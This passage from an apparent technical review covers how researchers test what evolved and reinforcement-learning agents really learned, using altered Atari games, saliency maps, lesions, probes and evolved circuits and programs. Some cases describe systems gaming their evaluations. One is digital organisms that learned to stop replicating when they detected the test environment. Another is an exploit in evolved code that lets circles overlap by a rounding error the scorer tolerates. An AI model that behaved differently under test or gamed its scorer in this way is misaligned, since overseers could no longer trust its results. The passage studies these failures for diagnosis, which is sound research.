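Blüml and colleagues wanted to check that their changes had not simply made the games harder. They recruited people online and analysed results from 128 of them, spread over 15 games with one altered version each. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 more, and then played the altered version for 15. Average human scores improved in 13 of the 15 games, whereas even the IMPALA agents lost more than half of their performance in 10.

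This is reasonable evidence that most of the changes did not make the games harder for people. But everyone played the altered version last, after up to half an hour of practice, and no group played the original twice for comparison. Practice may therefore explain some of the improvement. People could also adapt during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents' networks were fixed.

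The Pong result is especially weak as a human benchmark, because the participants lost badly in both versions. The paper's measure of change makes this hard to see. It subtracts the score of random play and divides by the original performance:

change = [(M_new − R_new) − (M_old − R_old)] / |M_old − R_old|,

where M is the player's score and R is the score of random play. PPO's change in Pong is (5.6 − 38.6) / 38.6, or −85%. For the human beginners the same formula gives an improvement of more than 50%, although they gained only three points and still lost by 12. The comparison supports the claim that the frozen paddle did not make Pong harder, but not the idea that people had mastered a game that the agents had failed to learn.

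Every algorithm's average performance fell across the study's 17 games and 32 alterations, but not always for the same reason. In Kangaroo, the player is meant to climb to the top of the screen and rescue a young kangaroo from monkeys. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, PPO's score dropped from 13,525 to zero, while human scores rose from 460 to 2,431. Delfosse and colleagues had already noted that punching monkeys earns more than reaching the young kangaroo, and that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor to do it. Removing the monkeys therefore removed both the danger and the agents' main source of points. The score of zero is good evidence that PPO had not learned to make the rescue, but the reward for punching monkeys explains that without any misleading visual cue.

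### Changes that alter more than intended

Atrey and colleagues call this problem a "fat-hand" intervention, a term borrowed from research on causation. Such an intervention changes something important besides its target, as a large hand might press two keys at once. They distinguish it from two other kinds of change.

| Kind of change | Picture | State of the game | Concept under study | Example |
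|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same | Adding faint noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Changes | Stays the same | Mirroring the scene |
| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes | Changes | Moving the player instantly to another place |

Whether a change is fat-handed depends on the explanation under test. Moving the player, for example, changes its distance from every enemy. That may not matter when testing whether the agent reads the score display, but it makes the move a poor way to test how the agent responds to enemies.

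Researchers make saliency maps by distorting the picture, such as by blurring one patch at a time, which does not change the state of the game. To test an explanation about tunnels or enemies, they need to move the tunnel or the enemy. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers to see how often researchers who relied on these maps had run such a test. They found 46 claims about agents, in 11 papers, that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three of the 46 had further experimental support, and for one of those the support was more saliency maps from additional runs. For the other two, researchers had altered the objects in the picture to see how the agent responded.

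The survey covers a small field up to 2019, and all the claims concern Atari games, so it is limited evidence about current practice. It does show how readily researchers published explanations without testing them directly. Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations on agents they had trained to play Breakout and Amidar. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of some Atari games that lets researchers set the position of each object.

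A popular explanation of skilled Breakout agents is that they learn to aim the ball through a tunnel in the wall of bricks, and the saliency map did highlight the area around one. If the agent had learned a general concept of a tunnel, the highlighted area should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when they moved it left and more salient when they moved it right. The paddle was on the right, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left along with the bricks, but the original pattern still did not return.

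This result undermines the map as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general. The result is weaker evidence about whether the agent aims at all, because the researchers measured brightness on the map, not where the ball went. The agent could have learned to aim only at tunnels on one side of the screen. Counting how often its shots entered a tunnel at each position would test that directly.

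**The score in Amidar.** In Amidar, the player travels along every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. Because the game is deterministic, an agent could in principle use the score to work out how far along a familiar route it was. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways:

- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 time steps.
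- They replaced it every 5 to 20 time steps with a random number from 1 to 200.
- They fixed it for the whole game at a number from 0 to 200.
- They started it at 3,000 and reduced it by 1 to 20 at every time step.

The measurements are averages of 50 samples over the first 1,000 time steps of play. All four changes altered the reward from its level in the ordinary game, usually because the agent died early, and some did more harm than others. The brightness of the score on the saliency map hardly changed. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant.

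The agent's play clearly depended on the score display, but the test doesn't show how. A score of 3,000 is unusual at the start of a game, and unusual digits might disrupt the network even if it never used the score as a guide. The route explanation more specifically predicts that if the display shows 150 when the true score is 100, the agent will make the move it normally makes at 150.

**Nearby enemies in Amidar.** From watching the maps, the researchers got the impression that enemies became more salient as they approached, which suggested that the agent had learned to notice nearby enemies and avoid them. They measured the distance and salience of five enemies over 1,000 frames. The paper concludes that there was no correlation, but its own figures are less tidy. For one enemy the correlation was −0.275, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸, which means that this enemy did tend to be brighter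 when it was closer. (The p-value treats successive frames as independent, so it exaggerates the certainty.)

The researchers then moved the enemies closer to the player and further away. For the same enemy the correlation was now −0.028, and for all five it lay between −0.063 and 0.039, with no p-value below 0.47. Something that varied with distance, such as the enemy's place in the maze, may have produced the original correlation. An observer with only the recording of ordinary play could easily have taken that correlation as support for the explanation.

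### When evolution adapts to the test

Unlike a saved policy, an evolving population can change in response to a test, as Charles Ofria found with his digital organisms. He wanted to study how they evolve robustness to harmful mutations when the mutation rate is high, but they could also improve by performing tasks that sped up their replication. To prevent this, he set the system to pause at every mutation, measure how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment, and delete any mutant that replicated faster than its parent.

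Replication rates stayed level at first but later rose, which the procedure should have prevented. Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating whenever they received those inputs. A mutant that would replicate quickly in the main population therefore did not replicate in the test, so the system kept it.

He next gave the test environment random inputs from the same distribution as in the main population, so organisms could no longer tell the two apart by a fixed set of inputs. This slowed the problem but did not stop it. Some organisms evolved to use the randomness to perform the speed-enhancing tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and the survivors could then replicate faster in the main population.

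Testing each mutant repeatedly would have only partly solved the problem. With ten independent tests, an organism that performs the task half of the time has about a one in 1,000 chance of passing them all by never performing it (0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024), but one that performs it 5% of the time still has a 60% chance. Ofria finally used the lineage check described earlier, which removed any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors, so the decision no longer depended on how a mutant behaved during one short test.

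Organisms had to pass each of his first two versions of the test to leave descendants, so each version had in effect become part of the fitness function. The same can happen more slowly when researchers choose or retrain agents by their scores on a published set of altered games. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that agents may overfit to HackAtari's particular changes, which would make it less useful for diagnosis. A designer can reduce this risk by keeping some changes out of training and selection and using them only on the finished policy.

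### When the altered scene is merely unfamiliar

An agent may score poorly in an altered game because the scene is so unlike anything in training, rather than because the agent relied on the changed cue. This is the main objection to the tests in this section, and one of HackAtari's own changes illustrates it.

When Blüml and colleagues coloured the paddle and ball in Breakout red, PPO's score fell from 391 to 4 and DQN's from 123 to 4. People, who had averaged about 8 in the ordinary game, scored about 10. The agents clearly depended on particular colours or levels of brightness. But a network that moved the paddle to wherever the ball was going, as the designer wanted, would have failed in the same way if it could no longer detect the ball. The result shows that the agents' detection of the ball was fragile, and gives no reason to think that they were following something else.

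The Pong calculation has the same gap. Suppose an agent follows the ball but loses track of it in any unusual scene, and so returns only 20% of balls when the opponent's paddle freezes. An agent that follows the paddle also returns 20%, so a result of one return in five balls is equally likely under both explanations and does not favour either.

No redesign can completely avoid showing the agent unfamiliar scenes. In ordinary Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle are nearly always at similar heights, so any test that separates them widely shows the agent a combination it has rarely seen. The designer can only limit how unfamiliar the scene is and look for evidence that the unfamiliarity did not cause the result.

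The most direct check is a control that changes the picture at least as much. Colouring every brick in Breakout red alters a much larger area than colouring the paddle and ball. With red bricks, PPO scored 413 and DQN 144, both slightly more than in the ordinary game, so an unusual picture was not enough to cause a collapse for them. The i-DQN agents' score, however, fell from 259 to 103, so a low score from them in another altered version would have to be interpreted more cautiously.

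"Equal size" is also hard to define, because two changes can alter the same number of pixels but affect a network very differently. Several different controls are therefore better than one. The published Pong scores compare the altered games with the ordinary one and include no control like the displaced paddle described earlier.

Changing the environment in graded steps can help test an explanation, provided that the designer measures the right thing. HackAtari includes versions of Space Invaders that shift the protective shields sideways by one or three pixels. DQN's score fell from 4,173 in the original game to 1,314 with the smaller shift and 475 with the larger one. PPO's corresponding scores were 1,406, 1,533 and 1,158. DQN's decline suggests that its agents depended on the shields' exact position, but agents that were merely confused would probably also do worse as the scene became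 less familiar.

The position of the agent's paddle in Pong would be more informative than its score. Suppose the designer places the opponent's paddle d pixels above the ball and records the height y at which the agent's paddle settles. If the agent combines the two cues in a simple way, then

y = b + wd,

where b is the height of the ball and w is the weight that the agent gives to the opponent's paddle. A pure ball-follower has w = 0 and a pure paddle-follower has w = 1. If the agent's paddle settles 3, 6 and 9 pixels too high for offsets of 4, 8 and 12, then w is 0.75. Confusion alone would be unlikely to produce errors in such regular proportion. Since the opponent normally follows the ball with a slight delay, the smallest offsets also occur in ordinary play, and the designer can begin with scenes that the agent already knows.

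It also helps to keep the scene natural. Atrey and colleagues object to blurring and masking because these produce pictures that the game could never draw, and the network's output for such pictures may mean very little. Changing the state of the game and letting it draw the picture avoids smudges and half-erased objects, but the situation can still be unfamiliar to the agent, as the Amidar score of 3,000 shows. The most natural test is to search many hours of unaltered play for the rare moments when the opponent lags well behind the ball, and see whether the agent follows the opponent or the ball. This evidence is less secure than evidence from a deliberate change, because something else may have caused the lag and affected the agent too.

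Unfamiliarity is a much less plausible explanation when the agent goes wrong in a competent and specific way. Delfosse and colleagues summarise an example from Langosco and colleagues (2022) in the platform game CoinRun. The agent was supposed to reach a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training, so it could succeed by learning either to reach the coin or to go right until the level ended. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, trained agents avoided it and headed for the end of the level.

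An agent confused by the misplaced coin would have no particular reason to reach the end of the level. The agent failed as it would if it had learned to "go right", which is stronger evidence for that explanation than a low score. A record of where the agent's paddle stopped would strengthen the Pong experiments in a similar way. If the paddle repeatedly stopped level with the frozen opponent, confusion would be a poor explanation.

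### What a passed test leaves open

A good result in an altered environment is evidence only against explanations under which the agent should have failed. If the robot on the lengthened straight turns correctly at five seconds, it is not using a simple three-second timer. But it may be responding to a painted line on the floor just before the corner, or to an echo from the far wall, rather than using its camera to see the bend. The designer could cover the camera, remove the line and pad the wall, one at a time, but must first think of each possibility. In the study of foraging networks, randomising the order of food and poison removed the regularity the researchers had found, but would have left any other regularity in place.

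A failure can also fit several explanations that differ only in detail. A robot that turns too early on the long straight could be counting seconds, strides or metres. Slowing it with a heavier load would help show whether it is counting seconds or metres. Testing for strides would require another change, perhaps a lower ceiling that forces it to take shorter ones. In CoinRun, moving the coin shows whether an agent is heading for the coin or the end of the level, but an agent that always runs right and one that looks for the final wall would behave alike unless the level ended on the left.

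Agents can also use several cues at once, which creates the same difficulty as redundant mutations. The IMPALA agents' good scores against the frozen opponent could come from following the ball, or from normally watching the opponent's paddle and switching to the ball when the two don't match. Hiding the ball briefly while the opponent continues to track it would help distinguish these explanations, because only an agent that can use the opponent's paddle should keep moving to the right height after the hidden ball changes direction.

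Atrey and colleagues tested networks without memory and warn that repeated changes would not work well on networks that have it, since the effects of one change may carry over to the next. A designer can avoid this by restoring both the episode and the agent's memory to the same saved state before each change.

The range of lengths tested also matters. A robot that copes when a straight takes two seconds longer to cross may fail when it takes twenty seconds longer, because the distant bend looks too small in its camera to be useful or because its gait drifts sideways. Good results at several lengths justify confidence about the lengths between them, but less confidence about lengths outside that range. If two networks work differently inside but behave the same on every course, the designer can tell them apart only by inspecting their internals.

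## Examining the inside of an evolved agent

Selection depends on what an agent does rather than how its parts do it, so a record of a successful agent's inputs and outputs mostly describes the task. Any controller that moves the walking robot 14 metres has to send its motors a suitable sequence of commands, and a recording of those commands reveals more about walking than about the network. To learn what produces the behaviour, an investigator has to measure signals inside the agent or test it under abnormal conditions, including damage to its parts.

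### Methods and their side effects

Evolved electronic circuits are a severe test of these methods, because they can depend on physical effects that no circuit diagram shows.

| Method | What it can reveal | Cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring an internal signal | Which parts are active, and when | The probe loads the circuit and may change its behaviour or stop it |
| Disabling or replacing a part | Whether the behaviour depends on that part | The replacement may cause faults of its own |
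| Changing the temperature or supply voltage | Whether the behaviour depends on the components' physical properties | Every component changes at once |
| Mathematical analysis | What must happen if certain assumptions hold | The whole circuit may be too complicated |
| Simulation | How the circuit behaves under many settings | The model omits any effect its author did not include |
| Rebuilding the circuit from separate components | Signals normally buried inside a chip | The new components have different physical properties |
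| Measuring power use or radio emissions | Whether anything is switching | The picture is rough, and fast power measurements require removing the capacitors that smooth the supply |
| Examining ancestors and close relatives | A simpler or slightly different form of the mechanism | The mechanism may have changed since |

Commercial chips are especially awkward to measure. Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, notes that test equipment can reach only a small region of them, and presents a circuit board built for such experiments. When a neural network runs as software, a program can copy every internal value without disturbing the network, but disabling a neuron still disturbs the others.

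### A circuit that distinguishes two tones

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes an experiment on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of small cells. Software sets what each cell computes and which neighbours it connects to. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady high output for one and a steady low output for the other.

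Evolution could use a 10-by-10-cell corner of the chip, described by 1,800 bits, but no clock and no outside components. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, but one cycle of a tone lasts either 1 or 0.1 milliseconds. The circuit therefore had to measure intervals about 100,000 times longer than its parts normally take to respond.

The program loaded each of 50 candidates onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

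Thompson first traced the wiring and found that only about half of the cells and wires had a path to the output. He then used a program to find the cells that mattered. It picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and measured the circuit's fitness again. If fitness fell, the program released the cell; otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another. This left a functional core of 32 cells.

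Some cells near one corner had effects too small for the fitness test to detect. For example, if ten clamps each lowered fitness by 0.1% and measurements varied by 0.5%, the program would probably accept all ten, although together they would lower fitness by 1%. For these cells, Thompson placed clamps by hand and watched the oscilloscope for several minutes to catch any rare spikes.

Redundant cells can mislead this kind of search, much as redundant mutations can. If two cells are interchangeable, the program clamps whichever it tries first, and the other then appears indispensable. The cells left unclamped are enough to produce the behaviour, but a clamped cell may be able to replace one of them. Repeating the search in a different order can help reveal such cells.

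Some cells, shaded grey in Thompson's diagram, had no wired path to the output, yet clamping them harmed performance. Clamping one of them severely damaged the circuit's behaviour, although its function output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that the grey cells might influence their neighbours through the shared power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

### What happened during a pulse

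A later investigation applied most of the methods in the table to this circuit. The investigators first treated the cells as if they were ordinary logic gates and drew the corresponding diagram, which had three parts, A, B and C. Whenever the input was high, a chain of gates broke all the feedback loops in A and B, so both parts settled to fixed values within 20 nanoseconds. Part C, the loop that supplied the output, also stayed constant.

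The circuit nevertheless responded to the length of a single high pulse, which is 50 microseconds for a 10 kHz tone and 500 microseconds for a 1 kHz tone. The output settled at the correct level within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a pulse, even though no gate appeared to have switched for nearly the whole pulse.

The investigators had good reason to distrust this finding, so they checked it in several ways. The chip's power consumption dropped to its resting level during a pulse. They also sent internal signals to an outside pin one at a time. This sometimes altered or destroyed the behaviour, but they observed every feedback loop while the circuit was still working. Finally, they built a detector on the chip for electrical glitches too brief to appear at a pin. They found no activity in any of these tests.

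A computer simulation with many different delays and stray capacitances never reproduced the circuit's behaviour, and neither did a copy built from separate chips. These failures suggested that the timing depended on a physical property of the original chip that the simulation and the copy lacked.

The investigators then examined the first ancestor that responded to frequency. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length, whereas its parent's output always oscillated at the lower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, and the mutations had changed only details such as the source of a cell's unused input. This was further evidence against a hidden signal circulating in the loops, because the mutations had not changed how the loops were built.

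From this evidence, the investigators could explain most of the process. Something in the chip changes slowly during a pulse. When the pulse ends, part A begins to oscillate from a state that depends on the pulse's length. Parts B and C then turn differences in the first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation into a steady output. The investigators reproduced this last stage in simulation and found that it depends on precise delays in the connections from A. The grey cells lie on or beside those connections, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells.

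The investigators could not explain how the chip stores the length of the pulse. They ruled out circuit activity, heat produced by the chip itself, and metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1. They guessed that a stray capacitance somewhere in the chip slowly charges or discharges, but they could not confirm it.

The partial explanation helped the investigators judge the circuit's long-term reliability, which fitness tests are too short to establish. Every high half-cycle returned all the gates to the same fixed state, so the investigators considered it very unlikely that the circuit would work for months and then malfunction.

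Thompson found that the circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree temperature range that occurred during evolution. When he cooled the chip to 23.5°C by opening the windows, or heated it to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for one of the tones flickered a small fraction of the time. Popular accounts make the circuit sound more fragile than this. Lehman and colleagues, for example, write that it worked only in the laboratory's specific temperature conditions.

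The circuit performed worse on another chip of the same type. When Thompson moved the final population to a different region of the original chip, the fitness of the best circuit fell by about 7%, but another member of the population scored within 0.1% of perfect there. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Lehman and colleagues present electromagnetic coupling as fact, though Thompson offered it only as one possibility.

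Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that evolution could not rely on the peculiarities of one chip. In *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*, Garvie, Flascher and colleagues (2020) did something similar on a smaller scale by evolving robot control circuits that worked in several areas of one chip. This also makes diagnosis easier, because an investigator can largely set aside explanations that depend on a quirk of one area. The circuit could still exploit an effect that all the areas share.

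### Circuits that used the laboratory

Examining a circuit's parts may not be enough if something outside the circuit contributes to its behaviour. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, Bird and Layzell describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator from ten transistors. The circuit was meant to produce a steady 25 kHz signal without the capacitors engineers normally use to set the timing. Because random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, the fitness function also gave some credit for a strong output, even if it was only noise.

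Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but on an oscilloscope they showed only a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. They seem to have been amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The fitness test lasted only two milliseconds, and the radio signal was steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

The physical details support this explanation. Tracks on the circuit board could act as an aerial, and they led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. A circuit needs high resistance like this to detect such a faint signal. When someone brought a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose, which confirmed the high resistance but did not identify the computers as the source of the signal. Bird and Layzell do not report turning off the computers or shielding the circuit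 to see whether the signal disappeared, which would be the most direct test.

In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while the oscilloscope used to measure them was connected, because it had become part of the circuit and gave current a path to ground. In a simulation, the circuit worked with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, which is good evidence for this explanation.

Another oscillator stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. After the researchers reloaded the circuit onto the board, it worked with the iron on or off, but it failed if they set the board's switches in a different order. The circuit evidently depended on some starting condition, such as a stored charge, which the disturbance from the iron could destroy. The first observation alone would have wrongly suggested that the circuit needed the iron.

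### The organism that counted its steps

An investigator can follow every instruction that evolved software runs. Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) did this in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior*, which examines an organism in Avida, the platform where Lenski and colleagues had evolved logical operations. Organisms earned extra computing time by following a winding trail of food and lost some for stepping off it. They could sense only the cell they were standing on, so the researchers thought the best possible organism would step one cell past the end of the trail, notice the empty cell and stop.

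In one of 50 populations, an organism did better than this on trails with only right turns, because it never stepped off them. Lehman and colleagues say that it stopped exactly at the end of the trail, but Grabowski and colleagues show it turning round and going back over cells it had already visited, which carried no penalty. On trails with left turns, it stepped one cell past the end, as expected.

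The researchers traced the program as it ran and found a loop of 16 instructions. A counter in memory starts at 1 and increases by 1 with each step, and the loop ends when it reaches 128, so it allows 127 steps. Both right-turn trails used during evolution had 127 steps after the third turn. The value 128 comes from an instruction at position 128 in the program, which copies its own position. In the organism's ancestry, a single inserted instruction had moved it there and produced the first organism able to complete both kinds of trail.

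Grabowski and colleagues also ran knock-out tests, disabling each instruction in turn, as Lenski and colleagues had done. The results seemed to contradict the trace, which showed the organism counting steps only on right-turn trails. The instruction that adds 1 to the count was necessary on left-turn trails but not on right-turn trails.

Further traces showed that without that instruction, the organism followed both kinds of trail badly. On a left-turn trail it got stuck in the loop and never copied itself. On a right-turn trail it missed the second turn, wandered off and stopped, but it left the loop by another route and copied itself. Organisms received their reward only if they copied themselves, so the knock-out test in effect measured whether copying still worked and didn't detect the damage to navigation. Counting how many cells of the trail the organism covered would have shown that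 damage.

To an observer, the organism appeared to follow the whole of one long, unfamiliar right-turn trail successfully, but tracing showed that it had never left the counting loop and so had failed to reproduce.

### A program that looked too small

Examining an evolved program can also show that a suspicious solution is correct. Babak Hodjat was testing the EC-Star system on the multiplexer problem, in which some inputs form an address that determines which of the other inputs the program should output. Evolution produced a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. According to Lehman and colleagues, the experimenters suspected a bug in the fitness calculation and expected to expose it by testing every possible input, but the program answered correctly each time.

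A careful reading of the code then explained why. The program used the order in which the system evaluated its rules, which made some of the expected rules unnecessary. For example, suppose a simpler program should output 0 when three switches are all on and 1 otherwise. If each rule has to be correct by itself, the program needs four rules: one for all three switches being on, and one for each switch being off. If the first matching rule decides the answer, the program needs only two: "if all three are on, output 0" and "otherwise, output 1".

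Like the elbow-walking robot, the small program was a legitimate solution. Hodjat's team could confirm this because the problem has a limited number of cases. A multiplexer with three address inputs and eight data inputs, for example, has 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible cases. The same check is impossible for a walking robot because nobody can test it on every possible floor.

### Lesions in a small network

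The counterpart of clamping in a neural network is a lesion, in which the investigator disables a neuron or connection and observes the effect. The choice of replacement value can determine the result. Imagine that a neuron in the walking robot has an output that varies between 0.6 and 0.8, and that it drives a motor neuron whose own output is

σ(5x − 3), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and x is the first neuron's output. In normal use, the motor neuron's output varies between 0.50 and 0.73. Setting x to zero lowers it to 0.05, and the leg may stop moving altogether. Setting x to its average of 0.7 gives a steady 0.62, so the leg keeps moving but no longer adjusts. The zero lesion makes the neuron look like the source of the movement, when its normal contribution may be only a small correction. The average isn't a perfectly neutral choice either, because the rest of the network may never have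 received a constant signal from that neuron.

A lesion shows that the behaviour depends on a neuron under the test conditions. Finding out what the neuron contributes requires examining how the network's activity changes over time.

### How one agent separated circles from diamonds

Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, analysed an agent that moves left and right as objects fall towards it. It had evolved to catch circles and avoid diamonds, which it detects with seven distance-sensing rays. Its network has seven sensory neurons, five interneurons between input and output, and two motor neurons. Each neuron's state s changes according to an equation of the form

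τ ds/dt = −s + (weighted outputs of other neurons) + (sensory input).

The state moves towards the sum of its inputs at a speed set by the time constant τ. If the inputs change suddenly, the state takes time to catch up, so the agent's next action depends partly on what it has sensed recently.

The agent scored 97.08% on 10,000 random trials. It first centres a falling object in its view and then scans back and forth across it. Beer began by changing the objects to find out which features mattered. The circle fits exactly inside the diamond, so the two differ only at the corners. Adding one corner to the circle's left or right side was enough to make the agent move away, while adding a corner pointing towards the agent made little difference. When tested with other shapes of various widths, the agent switched from catching to avoiding at an average width of 33.1. The circle is 30 wide and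 the diamond about 42. The agent was evidently responding mainly to width.

To find out when the agent committed itself, Beer swapped a circle for a diamond, or the reverse, at different moments during the fall. The effect of the swap rose and fell several times. An agent that seemed committed to catching during its first scan could still change course later. Taken at face value, as Beer puts it, this means that the decision was repeatedly made and unmade until the movement itself was nearly complete. (A shape that changes in mid-air is also outside anything the agent met during evolution.)

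He then studied the equations for the network, the agent's body and the falling object as one system with 16 variables: the states of the 14 neurons and the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent. In one analysis, he held an object still at each point in the field of view and calculated the speed the agent would eventually reach. This gave a map of where the agent tends to centre an object and where it tends to move away. In a real trial the object keeps falling, so the agent's speed lags behind the value on the map.

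In another analysis, Beer plotted the object's position and the output of one interneuron over many trials. The paths formed two bundles, one for each side on which the object first appeared, and the bundles wound around each other as the object fell. For circles, they met in the middle, which meant the agent caught the object. As Beer gradually changed the shape from a circle to a diamond, the bundles unwound and ended up apart.

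This picture also explained a mistake. The agent often caught shapes that were almost diamonds, although it avoided true diamonds and shapes less like them. In the plots for the near-diamonds, the bundles met at an earlier crossing. An explanation that accounts for an unexpected error deserves more confidence than one that accounts only for successes. However, Beer warns that a plot of three quantities may misrepresent a system with 16.

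In Beer's view, the behaviour arises from the network, body and environment together. If so, it may be a mistake to look for a neuron that recognises diamonds. A lesion to an interneuron could well ruin the agent's performance, but that would not make the neuron a diamond detector. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary on Beer's paper, Clark praises the paper as a concrete sample of what such analysis can realistically achieve. He also notes that behaviour of this kind seems, on the surface, well suited to the more traditional approach of breaking a problem into parts.

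### Reading and changing a trained network's plans

Beer's agent has 14 neurons, and it is hard to see how anyone could draw similar plots for a game-playing network with many thousands. Researchers who study larger networks often use a probe instead, a simple model trained to predict some fact from the network's internal activity. A common form is

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and p is the predicted probability that the fact is true. The investigator then tests the probe on examples that it was not trained on.

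Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied this approach to Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push may make a puzzle unsolvable. Their agent, DRC, is "model-free", meaning that nobody gave it a model of the game to plan with or trained it to build one. Watching it solve a difficult puzzle may not reveal whether it is planning ahead or has just learned good reactions to common arrangements of boxes.

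The researchers first used probes to look for concepts that a planner would need. They then examined how plans formed within the network's activity, and finally changed that activity to see whether the agent's behaviour changed. They report that the plans causally affected the agent's behaviour. They also found that the plans emerged in training at the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation when solving a puzzle, as one would expect of a planner. This timing is weaker evidence than the interventions, because several abilities may improve together during training.

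Bush and colleagues call their work the first mechanistic evidence that such agents can learn to plan. They compare the agent's method to a parallel form of bidirectional search, which works forwards from the current position and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet. That comparison is based on qualitative analysis, so it is less certain than the finding that the plans affect behaviour.

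The evidence from an intervention is stronger when the agent often follows the altered plan and would rarely have made the same move anyway. An investigator might alter the agent's internal activity so that it represents a plan to push a box left. If the agent then pushes left in 80 puzzles out of 100, compared with 10 without the change and 12 after a random change of the same size, the evidence is strong. If it pushes left in 70 after the random change, the result may have little to do with the plan. A large change can also produce patterns of activity that never occur in normal play, which are as hard to interpret as an unfamiliar scene.

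The intervention is essential because a probe can detect information that the network does not use. For example, a probe might predict elapsed time almost perfectly from the network activity of the robot on the left-bending course, even if the robot steers by camera, because the activity of a network with memory may change steadily throughout a run for other reasons. The probe's success alone would therefore not show that the robot relies on a timer. The designer would also train a probe for elapsed time only if they already suspected a timer.

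The designer can test the timer explanation by altering the activity at one second into the run to resemble the activity at two seconds, while leaving the camera picture unchanged. If the timer controls the turn, the robot should turn left about a second early, before it reaches the bend.

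## Evolved code and language-model agents: reading programs and transcripts

An investigator probing a neural network needs some idea of what to look for. Evolved programs are easier to start inspecting, because anyone who knows the programming language can read them. GenProg already evolved ordinary code, but its mutations were random edits. In newer systems, a language model proposes each change and can record a reason for it, so an elite's code can come with a history of explanations.

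### How a language model evolves a program

*EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that these systems share. It follows the usual evolutionary cycle, except that a language model reads the parent's code and returns an edit, often with a short description of the edit's purpose. An evaluation program scores each new version, and the system stores the version and its score in a database.

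One test problem is to fit 26 circles into a square without overlaps so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) reports that its system needed only about 150 programs to beat the solution from AlphaEvolve, a similar system built by Google DeepMind. The winning program lays the circles out in a spiral, then improves the layout with small adjustments and random jumps.

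ShinkaEvolve's language models can change a few lines of a program, rewrite it or combine it with another. Researchers mark which parts of the code may change, and the system rejects any edit that touches the rest. But a program may still interfere with its scorer when it runs, as GenProg's file-deleting program did.

The rule for choosing parents affects what an investigator will later find in the database. In one of ShinkaEvolve's rules, a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

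w = σ(λ(F − m)) × 1 / (1 + N),

where F is its score, m is the median score, N is the number of children it already has, and λ sets how much the score matters. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the motor neuron example. A program with an enormous score from an exploit has a first factor close to 1, so after nine children its w is about 0.1. A median program with no children has w = 0.5. The exploit therefore spreads less easily than it would if score alone decided, and unrelated programs survive for comparison. Its children may inherit the trick, however, and each of them starts again with N = 0.

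The description of a language model's edit gives the edit's purpose, which may not be why the score rose. For example, an edit to the circle program might be described as "store distances to avoid recalculating them" but also let neighbouring circles overlap by a millionth of a unit, which the scorer tolerates as a rounding error. Someone who read only the description would credit the stored distances. Reading the code reveals both changes, which can then be undone one at a time and the program rescored. This is much more practical than doing the same for the 5,000 weight changes in a single mutation of the walking robot's network.

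### Tools for inspecting a run

ShinkaEvolve stores each program's score, other measurements and any written feedback from the evaluator. At regular intervals, a language model summarises recent programs and lists the ideas that seem to work. Lange and colleagues also provide a viewer, and their tree of the circle-packing run highlights the path from the first program to the best one. OpenEvolve, another open-source system, has a web interface too. Liang and colleagues describe both interfaces as dashboards that let users review a run but not redirect it.

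Eight engineers and researchers viewed a display of a ShinkaEvolve run of 50 programs, and several found it overwhelming. One complained of "lots of information, but none of it helps me understand" what was happening. Two found the descriptions of edits most helpful, although the interface made these descriptions easy to miss. An experienced user on the research team had been pasting programs into ChatGPT to ask what the idea behind them was.

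In response, Liang and colleagues built EvoMaestro, which makes the descriptions more prominent. It can show any two programs side by side, draw the lineage of either, and use a language model to explain the code and annotate particular lines. By default, it also flags any program that scores at least 15% better than its parent. This would catch many sudden exploits, but an exploit that added 2% in each of 20 generations would raise the score by nearly half without being flagged.

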